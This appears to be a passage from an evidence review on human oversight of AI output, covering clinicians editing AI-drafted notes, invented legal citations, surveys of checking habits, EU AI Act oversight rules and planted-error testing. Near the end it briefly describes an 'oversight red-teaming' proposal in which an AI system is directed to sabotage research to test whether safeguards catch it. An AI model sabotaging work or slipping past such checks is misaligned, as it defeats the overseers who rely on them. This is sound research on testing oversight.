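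For language models, the closest equivalent is a test of emergency department notes at a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases in a simulated record system. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted this, and the least experienced one left it in.

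The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single error, and the physicians had written up the same patient earlier that day or shortly before. The drafts also contained six omissions. Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians' handwritten versions included the missing items, but they checked the edited drafts only for the invented procedure, so the study doesn't show how many omissions the physicians corrected when editing.

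Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The edited notes were shorter than the raw drafts, and on average the physicians scored them higher for conciseness but slightly lower for completeness (4.23 compared with 4.34 out of five) and correctness (4.38 compared with 4.45).

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors and omissions left in AI and physician summaries after both had been edited. At New York University, ten junior doctors edited two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by AI and one by the patient's physicians. They had ten minutes to read the record and three to edit each summary. Senior physicians, who didn't know which summary was which, then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations.

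Evaluators found the AI-based accounts more complete. But in 52 of 200 evaluations they judged the physician-based accounts freer of false statements, compared with 19 that favored the AI-based accounts and 129 that found no difference. Most of the differences were slight. The tool used models from 2023 and gave them summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Some inaccuracies evidently got through review under time pressure, so with this tool false statements were a greater concern than omissions.

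### What edits reveal

Several research groups have compared AI-drafted clinical notes with the versions clinicians signed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes at the University of California, Irvine, and found that 40% of the edited passages concerned tests and procedures and 27% concerned medication. One correction changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians reported spending extra effort restoring missing or misplaced details.

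Much of the editing has purposes other than correcting errors. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly cut and reorganised the drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced wording, they more often added an expression of uncertainty than removed one. Those additions may correct real errors, because a draft that states a probable diagnosis as certain is wrong even if every fact in it came up in the consultation.

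Such comparisons show what clinicians changed, but an error they missed looks the same as a correct passage they left alone. Edit counts don't help much either. At Davis, 15% of the 960 notes with editing data had no edits. These notes may have gone unread, but many may have needed no changes, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. To count the errors that remain, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings, as Zhou's team did. Fox and colleagues did not measure what a signing clinician would catch, but they suggest testing this on their notes at a realistic reading speed.

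Counting clinicians' edits is also an unreliable way to measure a scribe's omissions. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 consultations recorded by a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change that the scribe's input didn't support. Jeong and Byun did the work as interns at Abridge, which develops AI scribes and might benefit from a finding that some apparent omissions aren't scribe errors. The finding is still plausible, because a doctor might add information that wasn't in the recording, such as a test result that arrived later or something a nurse mentioned in the corridor.

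Leaving out information that the physician would have included, but that never came up in the consultation, would count as an omission in Taylor's survey but not in Draper's audit. Draper's rule is fairer for choosing between scribes, but the missing information matters to the patient under either rule, and only the clinician can add it.

### Whether a missing detail is an error

In the Seoul study, the AI drafts omitted six items. Each of the six physicians could have included each item in their own notes, but they left it out in 21 of these 36 opportunities (58%). Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items mattered little.

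This argument has some merit. If most doctors wouldn't record a detail, an auditor who counts its absence as an AI error holds the AI to a standard that the hospital doesn't apply to its staff. But physicians did include the item in 15 of the 36 notes, so it wasn't obviously unnecessary. The total may also hide large differences between items. For example, all six physicians might have left out three of the items, while only one of the six left out each of the others.

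Doctors may also leave things out because they are rushed or forget. If most doctors at a clinic forgot to warn patients on warfarin about ibuprofen, an AI draft without the warning would match normal practice, and the patient could still bleed. An AI draft that leaves out the same information as human notes is no worse than the existing service in that respect, but the patient may still have needed the information.

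Which of the two standards is useful depends on what a hospital is deciding. If it is deciding whether to introduce a scribe, it needs to know how the scribe's notes compare with those that doctors write unaided, which the census can't show because it had no human-written notes. To decide how carefully doctors should review the drafts, it needs a list of what the notes must contain, drawn up by people who have thought about the consequences. Human reviewers are a poor source for that list if they tend to leave out the same things as the AI, because they wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

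### Court filings and a government report

Outside medicine, most evidence on errors that survive review comes from failures that became public. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of court cases in which someone relied on material invented by an AI system, usually citations of nonexistent judgments. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involve people without a lawyer, who may have had no means of checking, but many others involve professionals.

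*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows how such errors can get past several lawyers. In 2025, a lawyer for the plaintiff used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm, who used it in the brief without knowing that AI had been involved. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing this part of the case, found the cited authorities persuasive enough to look them up and couldn't find two of them. When he asked about those two, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that removed them but kept other errors from the AI material. About nine of the 27 citations in the original brief were wrong in some way. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

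Two law firms therefore had the chance to stop the errors, and each may have assumed that the other had checked. The second failure is more surprising, because by then Wilner had asked the lawyers about two specific citations. They dealt with those two and missed the rest of the errors.

Also in 2025, the Australian government published a review of its system for penalising welfare recipients. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, which turned out not to exist. The report contained other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model. The government department said that the report's recommendations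 stood.

Rudge found the error because he happened to know the field. But once he suspected it, anyone with a library catalogue could confirm it.

### Why omissions rarely become incidents

Several things help bring invented case citations into the public record. The opposing lawyer has a motive and the means to check them, and whether a judgment exists is hard to dispute. They also point to AI, since lawyers rarely made up entire cases before chatbots.

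A missing precedent has almost none of these features. It is hard to find, and an opponent who notices it may have no reason to mention it if it would have helped the side that left it out. Even if the omission comes to light, it looks like ordinary poor research, so a judge would seldom have reason to ask whether the lawyer used AI, and the case wouldn't reach a database of AI errors.

A list of incidents can't show which kind of error is more common or which kind reviewers miss more often, because outsiders may discover and report some kinds more often than others. As a hypothetical example, suppose that among 1,000 briefs written with AI, ten contain an invented citation and 50 omit an important precedent. If outsiders discover and report half of the inventions but only 2% of the omissions, the public record will show five inventions and one omission, even though omissions were five times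 as common. Nobody knows the real numbers. Readers also can't calculate an error rate for legal work from Charlotin's database, because it doesn't include the AI-assisted filings that nobody complained about.

Researchers also study hallucination more than omission. Besides the conference search described earlier, Reiter searched the papers from EMNLP 2025, another large conference on language technology, and found 64 on hallucination and one on omission.

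This problem affects clinical audits less because the auditors choose the notes and have a transcript to compare them with. This may be one reason why omissions appear so often in medical audits and so rarely in incident reports. Some errors in medicine still go unseen, though. If the woman with the sore knee took ibuprofen and had a bleed, an investigator would have to ask what her clinic's message should have said, and then whether an AI system had drafted it.

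## Surveys of how people check

Audits count the errors in AI output but seldom record what reviewers did to find them. Surveys and interviews can provide some of this information, because people can describe when and how they check and why they sometimes don't. But people can't report errors they never noticed, so even honest answers don't show what share of errors they catch.

### What the American public reports

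*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey to ask people in detail about checking. In May 2025, the researchers surveyed a sample of 1,503 people that matched the US population in age, gender, race, region and income. The researchers work at Google, which sells generative AI products, and at the research institute of the Ad Council, which produces public service advertising.

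Seventy per cent of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. People who used it were about as aware of mistakes as people who didn't.

Kelley and colleagues then asked respondents an open question about whether they checked the results, and if so, why and how. They received 890 usable answers, which one member of the team sorted into categories.

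| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" | 117 | 13% |
| A general "yes" | 250 | 28% |
| Other answers that amounted to at least sometimes | 302 | 34% |
| Rarely or never | 216 | 24% |

The first three rows add up to the 75% who said they check at least sometimes, and the third row is calculated from that total. Someone who checks one answer in 20 could truthfully say they check at least sometimes.

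The most common method, which 25% mentioned, was to compare the answer with another source. This was usually a search engine or a website, sometimes one the AI had linked to. A few asked another AI tool or a human expert. Others read the answer for relevance, grammar or tone. Because respondents described their methods in their own words, some may have used methods they didn't mention.

Many people checked because they didn't trust AI or had seen it make mistakes, including citing references that didn't exist. Some checked only when the topic was important or when an error might embarrass them at work. Eleven per cent said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew.

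Those who didn't check often said they used AI only for unimportant things, or that they trusted it. One trusted it because it had access to the whole internet. Some objected to the effort of checking, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

### Opinions of warnings

Respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as positive (liked or helpful) or negative (disliked or unhelpful). "Verify the results" got four positive marks for each negative one, and "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5. Kelley and colleagues conclude that people dislike general warnings, but the second phrase still got more positive marks than negative ones.

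They advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell people how to check. Some respondents wanted this guidance. One complained that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for a quick way to do it.

However, a notice can work even if people dislike it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a general warning modestly increased the detection of fabricated answers. Kelley's respondents only rated the phrases, so the survey didn't test whether "Verify the results" would lead anyone to check more. Google also has a commercial interest in showing customers fewer reminders that its products make mistakes, although the preference for practical advice seems plausible.

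### Knowledge workers' accounts

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The survey asked about particular cases rather than general habits, and participants described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells such tools.

Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the tasks, or 59%. Lee and colleagues counted activities such as setting a goal and rewriting a prompt as critical thinking, so participants did not necessarily check the output in all of these tasks. Before answering, participants read examples of critical thinking that included verifying the accuracy of code, which may have encouraged them to recall checking.

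In their descriptions, 125 participants mentioned testing output against clear criteria, such as a client's requirements or whether code ran, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge. Only 23 mentioned opening the sources the AI had cited.

Participants who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%.

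These are correlations, and checking less isn't always a mistake. People may be most confident in AI on the tasks it does well, where a check is least likely to find an error. Checking less is risky when that confidence is misplaced. Some participants believed that AI output was always truthful, and 58 described difficulty inspecting it, for example because they didn't know the subject.

Lack of time was a barrier for 44 participants. One salesperson had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and had little time to think about what the AI wrote. Eleven others did not see careful thought about the output as part of their job. One of them, a marketing writer, left verification to another part of the team. That can work well if those colleagues know that nobody else is checking. In the *Lacey* case, neither law firm seems to have realised that the other was not checking.

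### Researchers observed at work

People may not check AI outputs the way they say they do. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use AI for about half an hour each on research tasks they had already planned. The academics thought aloud and then answered questions. To avoid prompting extra checks, the researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

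Many of the academics described verification as central to their profession, and nine said they didn't trust language models, but they checked selectively. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this point may never come. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model but decided that the error didn't matter for her purpose.

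Several decisions about what to check had more to do with convenience or familiarity than with risk. The academics checked some claims in AI summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read. After finding one quotation accurate, another participant didn't check the next two.

Some of the academics' checks failed. Links led to the wrong page, or a search for the AI's wording found nothing because the AI had paraphrased the source. One participant rejected a paper because a search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

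The study is small, and the academics may have been more careful because they were being watched. While thinking aloud, they didn't mention most of their quick decisions not to check, which suggests that people can't reliably report such decisions in a survey.

### Whether anyone looks for what is missing

None of the checking methods that Kelley and colleagues report involved looking for missing information. Their survey also asked how often AI makes five kinds of mistake, such as getting facts wrong or making things up. Leaving something out was not one of the five, and the closest was failing to follow the instructions in the prompt. An open question followed, and some respondents may have mentioned omissions in answers that the researchers didn't quote.

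A few workers in Lee's survey did look for omissions. One checked that a summary took all the information into account. A teacher noticed that a picture she had generated about hand washing lacked soap dispensers, so she added them to her prompt. She caught the omission by thinking about what the picture needed to show, as the doctor would have to do with the reply about the sore knee.

One of the academics asked for papers on storytelling in the design of health projects, and the first answer opened by mentioning storytelling. He realised that the suggested papers were not about storytelling only when he looked back through the conversation after a second answer. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance", in which an answer repeats the words of a request without fulfilling it.

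These examples show that some people look for omissions, but not how many do. A survey would have to ask about omissions directly to measure that.

### Estimates of correction time

Official statistics don't yet show how long workers spend correcting AI output. In March 2026, the US Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours their work would have taken without it. In *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the bureau says 56% reported saving up to two hours and 30% reported saving three hours or more. Another 10% reported no saving, and 3% said AI had added time. Their answers should account for time spent on corrections, but the bureau doesn't report that time separately.

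The available estimates of correction time come from businesses, most of which sell workplace software:

- Workday, which sells human resources software, surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025. Quartz reports that 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, and that about 37% of the time saved went on correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. This typically took one to two hours a week, according to Brightmine's *Employees waste 1.5 weeks a year 'correcting' AI output*.
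- Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 Americans who use AI at work. They spent an average of 4.5 hours a week fixing its output, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026).
- Glean, which sells AI tools for the workplace, surveyed 6,000 people in the US, UK and Australia, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains*. They estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week. They also spent more than six hours checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, as reported in Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*.
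- Tech.co, a business technology website, surveyed small and medium-sized companies. They spent 26% of their AI time reworking output, which included editing and fact-checking, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*.

The weekly estimates range from one hour to more than six, partly because the surveys asked different people about different activities. About half of Workday's respondents held leadership roles, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so they don't represent a typical workforce. The sponsors may also benefit from the results. In BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*, a Workday executive contrasted his company's products with tools that leave users to check facts.

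It is also unclear whether Glean's respondents had already subtracted the time they spent checking and fixing from the hours they said AI saved them. If they had, AI saved them 11 hours a week, and if not, less than five. Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management who co-authored the study, said that most people don't realise how much time they spend on the tools to get the savings they report. The developers in METR's first trial also wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

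None of these figures separates the time spent looking for errors from the time spent fixing them. Since people correct only the errors they find, long hours of correction may mean the AI performs badly or the employee checks its work carefully.

### Why people can check often and still miss most errors

The physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and Kaufman's programmers accepted about half of the faulty assertions. These results don't contradict a survey in which 75% of people say they check, because the survey didn't measure how many errors they catch.

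A survey could correctly find that 75% of workers check AI output even if workers overall catch only 15% of the errors in it. Suppose each worker who checks reviews half of the output they receive and finds 40% of the errors in that half. If errors are spread evenly across workers and their output, the share caught is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 15%.

Occasional checking also explains how another survey could give such a different impression. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). KPMG (2025) reports that, at work, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes because of AI. Someone who checks important answers and accepts the rest could be counted in both this 66% and Kelley's 75%.

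People may also check the wrong thing. Kelley and colleagues note that people who check only suspicious-looking answers may miss errors that are hard to detect. An academic who confirms that a cited paper exists still doesn't know whether it supports the claim. Participants in Dissanayake's coding experiment often did extra checks that didn't expose the defect.

Some respondents probably exaggerate how much they check. Most people know they ought to check, and people tend to give survey answers that make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability bias. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking after two questions about AI's mistakes, which may have strengthened this tendency. But respondents answered online, with no interviewer to impress, and one admitted to never checking "out of laziness". Neither survey compared people's answers with their behaviour, so the size of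 any exaggeration is unknown.

Even people who answer honestly may overestimate their checking, because they remember the errors they caught and seldom learn about the ones they missed. Dissanayake's participants were usually confident in code that still contained a defect. Some of Kelley's respondents had stopped checking because they had come to trust AI. The AI may have been reliable, or they may have overlooked its errors, and they couldn't tell which from their own experience. If the doctor sends the reply about the sore knee without the ibuprofen warning, and the patient happens not to take any, the doctor will remember the draft as a good one.

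## Human review as a safeguard

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 replies for a clinic, 100 of them contain one serious error each, and the doctor who reviews them fixes a third of the errors. About 67 replies would still contain a serious error, so review would cut the error rate from 10% to about 6.7%. These numbers are assumptions, although the physicians in Biro's experiment fixed about a third of the faulty drafts.

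### What a second reviewer adds

The clinic could add a second doctor who also catches a third of errors. If her misses are independent of the first doctor's, she catches a third of the remaining 67 and leaves about 44. If she misses exactly the same errors as the first doctor, 67 remain. With k independent reviewers who each catch a share d of the errors, the number left from 100 is

100 × (1 − d)^k

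At a detection rate of one third, it would take six independent reviewers to leave fewer than ten errors.

Real pairs of reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Doctors with the same training may have the same gaps in their knowledge, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already checked a reply may read it less carefully. If the second doctor catches only 10% of what is left, 60 errors remain. The InkSync auditors caught roughly half of what the writers had missed, but they had a tool to help them.

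A second review also takes more time per error fixed. Reading all 1,000 replies at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which works out to an hour and a half per error fixed for the first doctor and two and a quarter hours for an independent second doctor.

Agreement between reviewers can be misleading. Suppose two doctors review the same drafts separately and each finds 33 errors, 11 of which are on both lists. The second doctor found a third of the first doctor's errors, so she probably found about a third of all errors, which suggests a total of about 100. If both doctors had found the same 33 errors, this calculation would suggest that they missed none, even if there were others that both had missed.

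The evidence doesn't settle whether reviewers catch omissions less often than inaccuracies, but if they do, the results also change. In the second and third rows below, each reviewer catches half of the inaccuracies and a sixth of the omissions. All the error counts and detection rates in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed errors in 1,000 drafts | Assumed detection rate | Left after one review | Left after two independent reviews |
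|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of any kind | One third | 67 | 44 |
| 50 inaccuracies and 50 omissions | One half and one sixth | 67, including 42 omissions | 47, including 35 omissions |
| 20 inaccuracies and 80 omissions | One half and one sixth | 77, including 67 omissions | 61, including 56 omissions |

In the first two rows, one review leaves the same number of errors. The second reviewer catches fewer errors in the second row, because more of those remaining are hard to catch. Omissions also grow from half of the errors to almost three quarters, so a clinic that checked the approved replies only for false statements would overestimate how well review had worked. If the true rates are as close as in Biro's experiment (about 35% and 30%), these effects almost disappear.

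Better drafts can help more than a second reviewer. Halving the number of faulty drafts would leave 50 errors without any review, and 33 after review by the original doctor. But people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, as they did in Wolfe's search experiments. If the doctor caught only one fifth of the errors, 40 would remain.

### What the rules require of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

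- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

These requirements don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in one annex of the Act, which include the examples above. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A tool that only drafts routine replies to patients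 may not count as high-risk.

Article 14 does not explicitly require evidence that overseers detect errors. It sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention tests with planted errors. The word "effectively" arguably implies such evidence, since it would be odd to call oversight effective if it missed two thirds of serious errors. But a provider might also claim to comply by explaining automation bias to users, and the warning experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that awareness is a poor substitute for detecting errors.

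*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining clear standards for effective oversight is an unsolved challenge, and predicts that testing for compliance will be complex. The EU attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, which could therefore still include a detection test. The amended rule on staff training is less demanding. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

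The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. Separate verification should make the two people's errors more independent, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether it does.

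In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. This professional duty applies whether or not the lawyer used AI, and a lawyer who files an invented citation without looking it up has plainly not met it. But courts usually enforce the duty after something has gone wrong, as in the *Lacey* case, and don't ask lawyers to show beforehand that they can catch errors in AI drafts.

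The duty is also weaker for omissions. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding precedent that directly contradicts their client's position if the other side hasn't mentioned it, but only if they know about it. A lawyer who never learns of a precedent that an AI draft left out hasn't broken this rule, though poor research may breach the separate duty to be competent.

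### The argument over false assurance

Critics argue that requirements like these create a false sense of safety. The central claim of the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Reviewers who rarely do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

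Omissions in notes written by AI scribes could be especially hard to catch. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so clinicians who rely on AI scribes may recall less about their patients. A doctor who has forgotten that her patient takes warfarin is unlikely to notice that a warning about ibuprofen is missing.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve output that is confident and easy to skim, developers treat these approvals as a sign of quality, and training then makes the output even more confident and easier to skim. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened. The evidence for declining skill is stronger, though much of it comes from self-reports or studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with AI. There is little direct evidence that reviewers catch a smaller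 share of errors after months of checking AI output.

Another objection concerns blame. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal, Nanda Min Htin argues that laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can do the job. The reviewer then becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Similarly, a clinic that gives a doctor too little time to check her messages could still blame her for approving a faulty one.

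US courts often judge negligence with a formula that resembles the earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss, or B < P × L. The formula has no separate term for the detection rate. If a court ignores that rate, a cheap review can look like a reasonable precaution even if it catches few errors.

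Htin proposes holding organisations negligent if they put a person in charge of an AI system without designing the task around human abilities. Htin also proposes that courts presume a developer was negligent if its AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, unless the developer could document that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would put more pressure on the companies that can change the system. However, documenting that a developer followed a standard doesn't show that reviewers catch errors.

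Many of Htin's examples involve people, such as drivers and pilots, who passively monitor a machine and have seconds or minutes to react. A doctor reading a draft at her desk can stop and look something up, so those examples may exaggerate how badly she will do at catching mistakes.

Defenders of review can accept its low detection rates and still want to keep it. In the opening example, the doctor protects 33 patients from a serious error, and they would lose that protection if she were fired. People and models also make mistakes on different items, as Shi and colleagues found, so even a reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can catch some of its mistakes.

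Whether false assurance does harm depends on what an organisation would have done without it. Suppose a clinic can choose between a cheap model that produces 100 faulty drafts in 1,000 and an expensive one that produces 40. The clinic wrongly believes that its doctors catch 90% of faulty drafts, so it expects only ten to get through with the cheap model and buys it. If the doctors actually catch a third, 67 get through, compared with 27 if the clinic had bought the expensive model. The clinic's mistaken confidence in review therefore lets through 40 more faulty drafts, which is more than the 33 that review catches.

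Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to keep human reviewers and support them better, and Htin calls human oversight a starting point, so the two sides are closer than they may seem. They mainly disagree about whether an organisation may treat review as a safeguard before it has measured what its reviewers catch.

### An experiment with human decision gates

A favourable result for the claim that design matters comes from automated social science. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out whole studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper, using four collections of data on health and population. They compared two workflows that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

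- In the unconstrained workflow, the agents wrote their own code for the data and statistics, and moved from each stage to the next without human approval.
- In the redesigned workflow, fixed code handled the data and statistics. A person also had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper.

Three experts judged the results without knowing which workflow produced them. They found a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that didn't match the statistics, in 72 of 100 unconstrained runs and 16 of 100 redesigned ones.

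The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from people, because Zhu and colleagues introduced the human gates and the fixed code together. They tried to separate the two in a smaller test on two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Runs with a critical failure, out of 20 | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 | 7 |
| Code written by the model | 9 | 14 |

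Both changes seem to help. On average, the gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 41-point reduction to a 1-point increase.

The way the researchers counted failures also favours the gates. They counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve a paper because of a flaw, since the flawed paper went no further. That is reasonable for a safeguard, but a person who refused every paper would have had a failure rate of zero. The results don't include the gates' false alarm rate, which readers would need to rule out that possibility.

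This choice seems to have made a large difference. The experts judged the method for establishing cause and effect inadequate in 35 of the 100 redesigned runs, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with an inadequate method therefore didn't count, presumably because a person had withheld the paper. Counting them all would have made the comparison at least 35 failures against 72. The redesigned workflow still looks better, but part of its advantage comes from stopping bad studies rather than producing good ones.

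One example shows how hard it is to divide credit between the people and the code. The agents tried to estimate whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. A test in the fixed code showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, which made the comparison unreliable. Early drafts played this down, later rounds of review treated it as serious, and a person finally refused to approve the paper, with the test providing the crucial evidence for that decision.

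Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at the gates, what they looked at, or whether others would have made the same decisions. The results therefore can't show how many flaws the people noticed for themselves.

### Measuring reviewers with known errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in their ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries", and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, switch tasks or get more training. Planting errors is already a well-established way for researchers to measure detection. There is less evidence that it improves review, although feedback may have helped the participants in Dissanayake's coding experiment.

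Measuring one person's detection rate takes many planted errors. If a doctor catches 7 out of 20, her detection rate is 35%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%. If she catches 35 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 26% and 45%. A clinic would therefore get a useful figure for a whole team much sooner than for each doctor.

The clinic would also have to plant omissions, which are harder to create than inaccuracies, count false alarms on unaltered drafts, and block any reply that still contained a planted error. Planting errors makes them more common, which may keep doctors alert. If so, patients would benefit, but the measured detection rate would overstate how many errors doctors would catch once the planting stopped.

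Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. A clinic could reduce both risks by using the results to change workloads and tools rather than to rank doctors.

AI companies could test their oversight in a similar way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. The proposal focuses on automated safeguards, but a company could also count what its human reviewers catch.

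### Lists, priorities and limits on volume

A reviewer could write down what the output must contain before reading it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend more broadly that people record their own view before they see the AI's. The doctor might note "on warfarin, so no ibuprofen" before opening the draft about the sore knee, and then look for the warning.

Separate checks against a list of facts helped Fox's machine judges find omissions, but no experiment described here tested this method on people reviewing AI drafts. The best indirect evidence is that people were fairly good at finding some gaps when a task brief stated the requirements. A list written from the source also leaves out any danger that neither the source nor the reviewer mentions. If the doctor writes full notes for every message, using a draft may save her little time.

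Organisations can also concentrate review where errors would do the most damage. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 replies are high-stakes, errors are spread evenly, and the doctor has 1,000 minutes. If a one-minute check catches a third of errors and a five-minute check catches 60%, she has two options:

| | One minute on every reply | Five minutes on each high-stakes reply |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes errors left, out of 20 | 13 | 8 |
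| Other errors left, out of 80 | 53 | 80 |

With these assumed rates, concentrating review on high-stakes replies leaves more errors in total but fewer high-stakes ones. It is the better choice if a high-stakes error does more than about five times as much harm as another error. However, someone has to recognise the high-stakes replies first. Software that sorted messages by their draft replies might have put Biro's ketoacidosis case in the wrong group, because the draft attributed the symptoms to a stomach bug.

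Limiting volume is the simplest way to give reviewers more time for each output. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks and shifts. The evidence for a limit is indirect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. By then, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code.

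Reviewers still formally reviewed about 80% of other code, so a manager who tracked only that share would have missed the decline. Fewer comments may mean that reviewers paid less attention, or that the additional code was simpler or better. Neither that finding nor the rise in review work at the software company in He's study shows where a limit should be. An organisation could find out by planting errors and varying how many outputs each reviewer handles.

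### Comprehension audits

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice faults. A comprehension audit instead tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes such audits for companies that use AI to develop new AI systems:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it.
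2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, and question them for up to about 90 minutes on how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team can't use AI to produce its answers.
3. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Each important part needs at least one person who understands it, but nobody has to explain things about AI models that the whole field doesn't yet understand.
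4. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

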